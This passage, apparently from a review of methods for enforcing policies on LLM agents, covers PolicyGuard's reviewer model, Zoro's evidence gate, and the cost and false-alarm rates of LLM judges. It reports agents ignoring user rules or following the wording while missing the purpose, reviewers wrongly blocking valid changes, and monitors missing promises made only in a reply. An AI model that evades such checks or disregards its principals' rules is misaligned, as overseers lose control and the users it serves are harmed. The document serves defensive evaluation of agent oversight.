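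PolicyGuard therefore backs up the checklist with a second model. Whenever the agent tries to change something, such as a booking, this model reads the call, the conversation, the checklist and the original policy. It either lets the call through or blocks it and sends the agent an explanation of what is missing. Calls that only look something up go through unchecked.

The second model needs the conversation because many rules depend on it. A booking call looks the same whether or not the passenger agreed to the price. By the researchers' count, 29 of the 43 requirements depend on what someone said or on information the agent looked up earlier. When they removed the dialogue from a version that worked from the policy alone, GPT-5.4 completed none of its 104 runs of tasks that required a change, compared with 26% when the dialogue was included.

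The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks from an extended version of tau-bench that each agent got right in all four attempts. In the last column, the reviewer was the same model as the agent.

| Agent | No check | Code that can't read the dialogue | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of the gain came from requests that the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 of those tasks correctly every time. On the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT-5.4 got only five right in all four attempts and Gemini got six, the same as without PolicyGuard. The results in other businesses were weaker. GPT-5.4 improved by one task out of 114 in retail and by one task in telecoms, which could easily be chance.

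A separate review also worked better than asking the agent to check itself. GPT-5.4 got 50% of the airline tasks right when it had to reconsider each change using the same policy and checklist, compared with 58% when PolicyGuard reviewed the changes in a separate call to the same model.

PolicyGuard added 13 seconds to the average task with GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini. The cost of 200 GPT-5.4 runs rose from $10.83 to $13.08. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as the reviewer, the delay almost disappeared, but the success rate fell from 58% to 52%.

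The reviewer sometimes blocked valid changes. In one task, a passenger told the Gemini agent that he confirmed the changes and the payment and that it should go ahead, but the reviewer rejected this because he hadn't literally answered "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but only once with it. In another task, the reviewer required the agent to offer insurance again, with the price and benefits, to someone who had already declined it, because the checklist had turned a description of the insurance into a required statement.

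The reviewer also let some bad calls through. In one, the agent stated that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the reviewer accepted this, but the payment system refused the charge. A reviewer that reads the dialogue can still be wrong about facts in the database, so the shop should keep the limits built into its refund tool.

PolicyGuard reviews tool calls, so it misses promises made only in the reply, such as when the shop's assistant writes "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool. Writing "you'll have it by Friday" involves no tool call either, so the ban on delivery dates needs a check on the reply itself.

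### Asking for evidence before the next step

The employee who sets her own refund limit can't write a solver rule, and she may not notice when the assistant ignores her limit. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people in a similar position, who direct coding agents in ordinary language and keep their standing rules in a file.

Zoro attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. The user can mark a rule as strict, and the agent can't move on until it submits evidence that it followed the rule, such as the code it wrote. For some rules, it also has to run a test. If the agent tries to skip the evidence, the software rejects the step and lists the rules that still need evidence. The user can review the evidence and add a note where a rule didn't work as intended, and a model later uses the notes to propose a clearer rule.

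Twelve experienced programmers used Zoro for two tasks each. Of the 56 rules they used in both tasks, the agent applied 43 correctly in the first. The participants refined the other 13, and the agent applied 12 of those correctly in the second task. The study had no comparison group that kept the old wording, so the agent might have applied some of them correctly anyway. At the first task's 77% success rate, it would have applied about ten of the 13 correctly without refinement. But rules that have failed once are probably harder than average, so the refinement may have helped more than that comparison suggests.

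A controlled test isolated the gate's effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked on nine programming tasks through the coding tool Cline. The model followed 51% of the rules when they were only in a file, 68% when they were attached to the plan, and 80% when it also had to provide evidence. Each task ran only once under each condition, but two people graded the results and agreed closely.

The gain was largest for rules about the process, such as moving old data after changing a database or asking before choosing a new colour. The agent followed 35% of these without Zoro and 87% with it. For rules about the code itself, compliance rose from 59% to 75%. An agent can imitate code already in the project, but the finished code may show no sign that the agent should have asked someone first. The shop's refund rule is also about process, since it requires the assistant to involve a human.

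Even with the gate, the agent broke one rule in five. The gate ensures that evidence exists, but not that the agent followed the rule. Ma and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to gaps in the rules that let the agent follow the wording and miss the purpose. The full process also used about four times as many tokens, and five of the twelve programmers found it mentally tiring.

### Delay, false blocks and rules of manner

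The overhead varies widely. The table's figures come from different tasks and machines, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Without it | With it | Can it check rules of manner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | 46.8 s per reply | 54.8 s | Only when a message conflicts with the rule |
| Output monitor | 46.8 s per reply | 69.4 s | Yes, as well as the model can judge |
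| In-car system | 3.2 s per turn | 19.2 s | Mainly through its reviewing model |
| PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 | 32.4 s per task | 45.3 s | No, it reviews only actions |
| Zoro | 1× tokens | About 4× | Only through the evidence the agent submits |

The times for the two monitors come from conversations without a conflict, and would be longer whenever the model had to start again or revise. A customer asking about a parcel would notice a 19-second wait on every turn, but might accept it when getting a refund. The shop can keep most replies fast by running the slow checks only before a refund.

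LLM judges performed very differently in two of these studies. Gemma almost always noticed that a reply was in French, while GPT-4.1 approved four out of five texts that broke a constraint. The studies used different models and prompts, but the questions also differed in difficulty. It is easier to notice that a reply is in the wrong language than that it has 123 words, which requires counting. The shop should use code for such counts and test its judge on replies that it knows to be bad, because a test with only good replies can't detect a judge that approves everything.

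Rules about manner remain the hardest to enforce. A judge can assess whether a reply is warm or contains a challenge, but in the audit of the career-reflection agent, human coders agreed least about challenges. Such a rule may also apply to the conversation as a whole. "Ask gently challenging questions" doesn't require one in every reply, so a gate that checked each reply separately would make the agent argumentative. The software would have to count challenges across the session, using a model to identify them.

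The share of blocks that are false also depends on how often the assistant breaks the rule. In a test where half the outputs were bad, NSVIF with GPT-4.1 caught about 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed about 5% of the good ones. Suppose a checker with the same error rates reads 1,000 of the shop's replies, of which 50 break a rule. It would catch about 47 of them but also flag about 44 good replies, so nearly half its alarms would be false. False alarms hardly matter if they only make the assistant rewrite a sentence. But if each alarm sends a refund to staff for review, nearly half their reviews would be of refunds the assistant had handled correctly.
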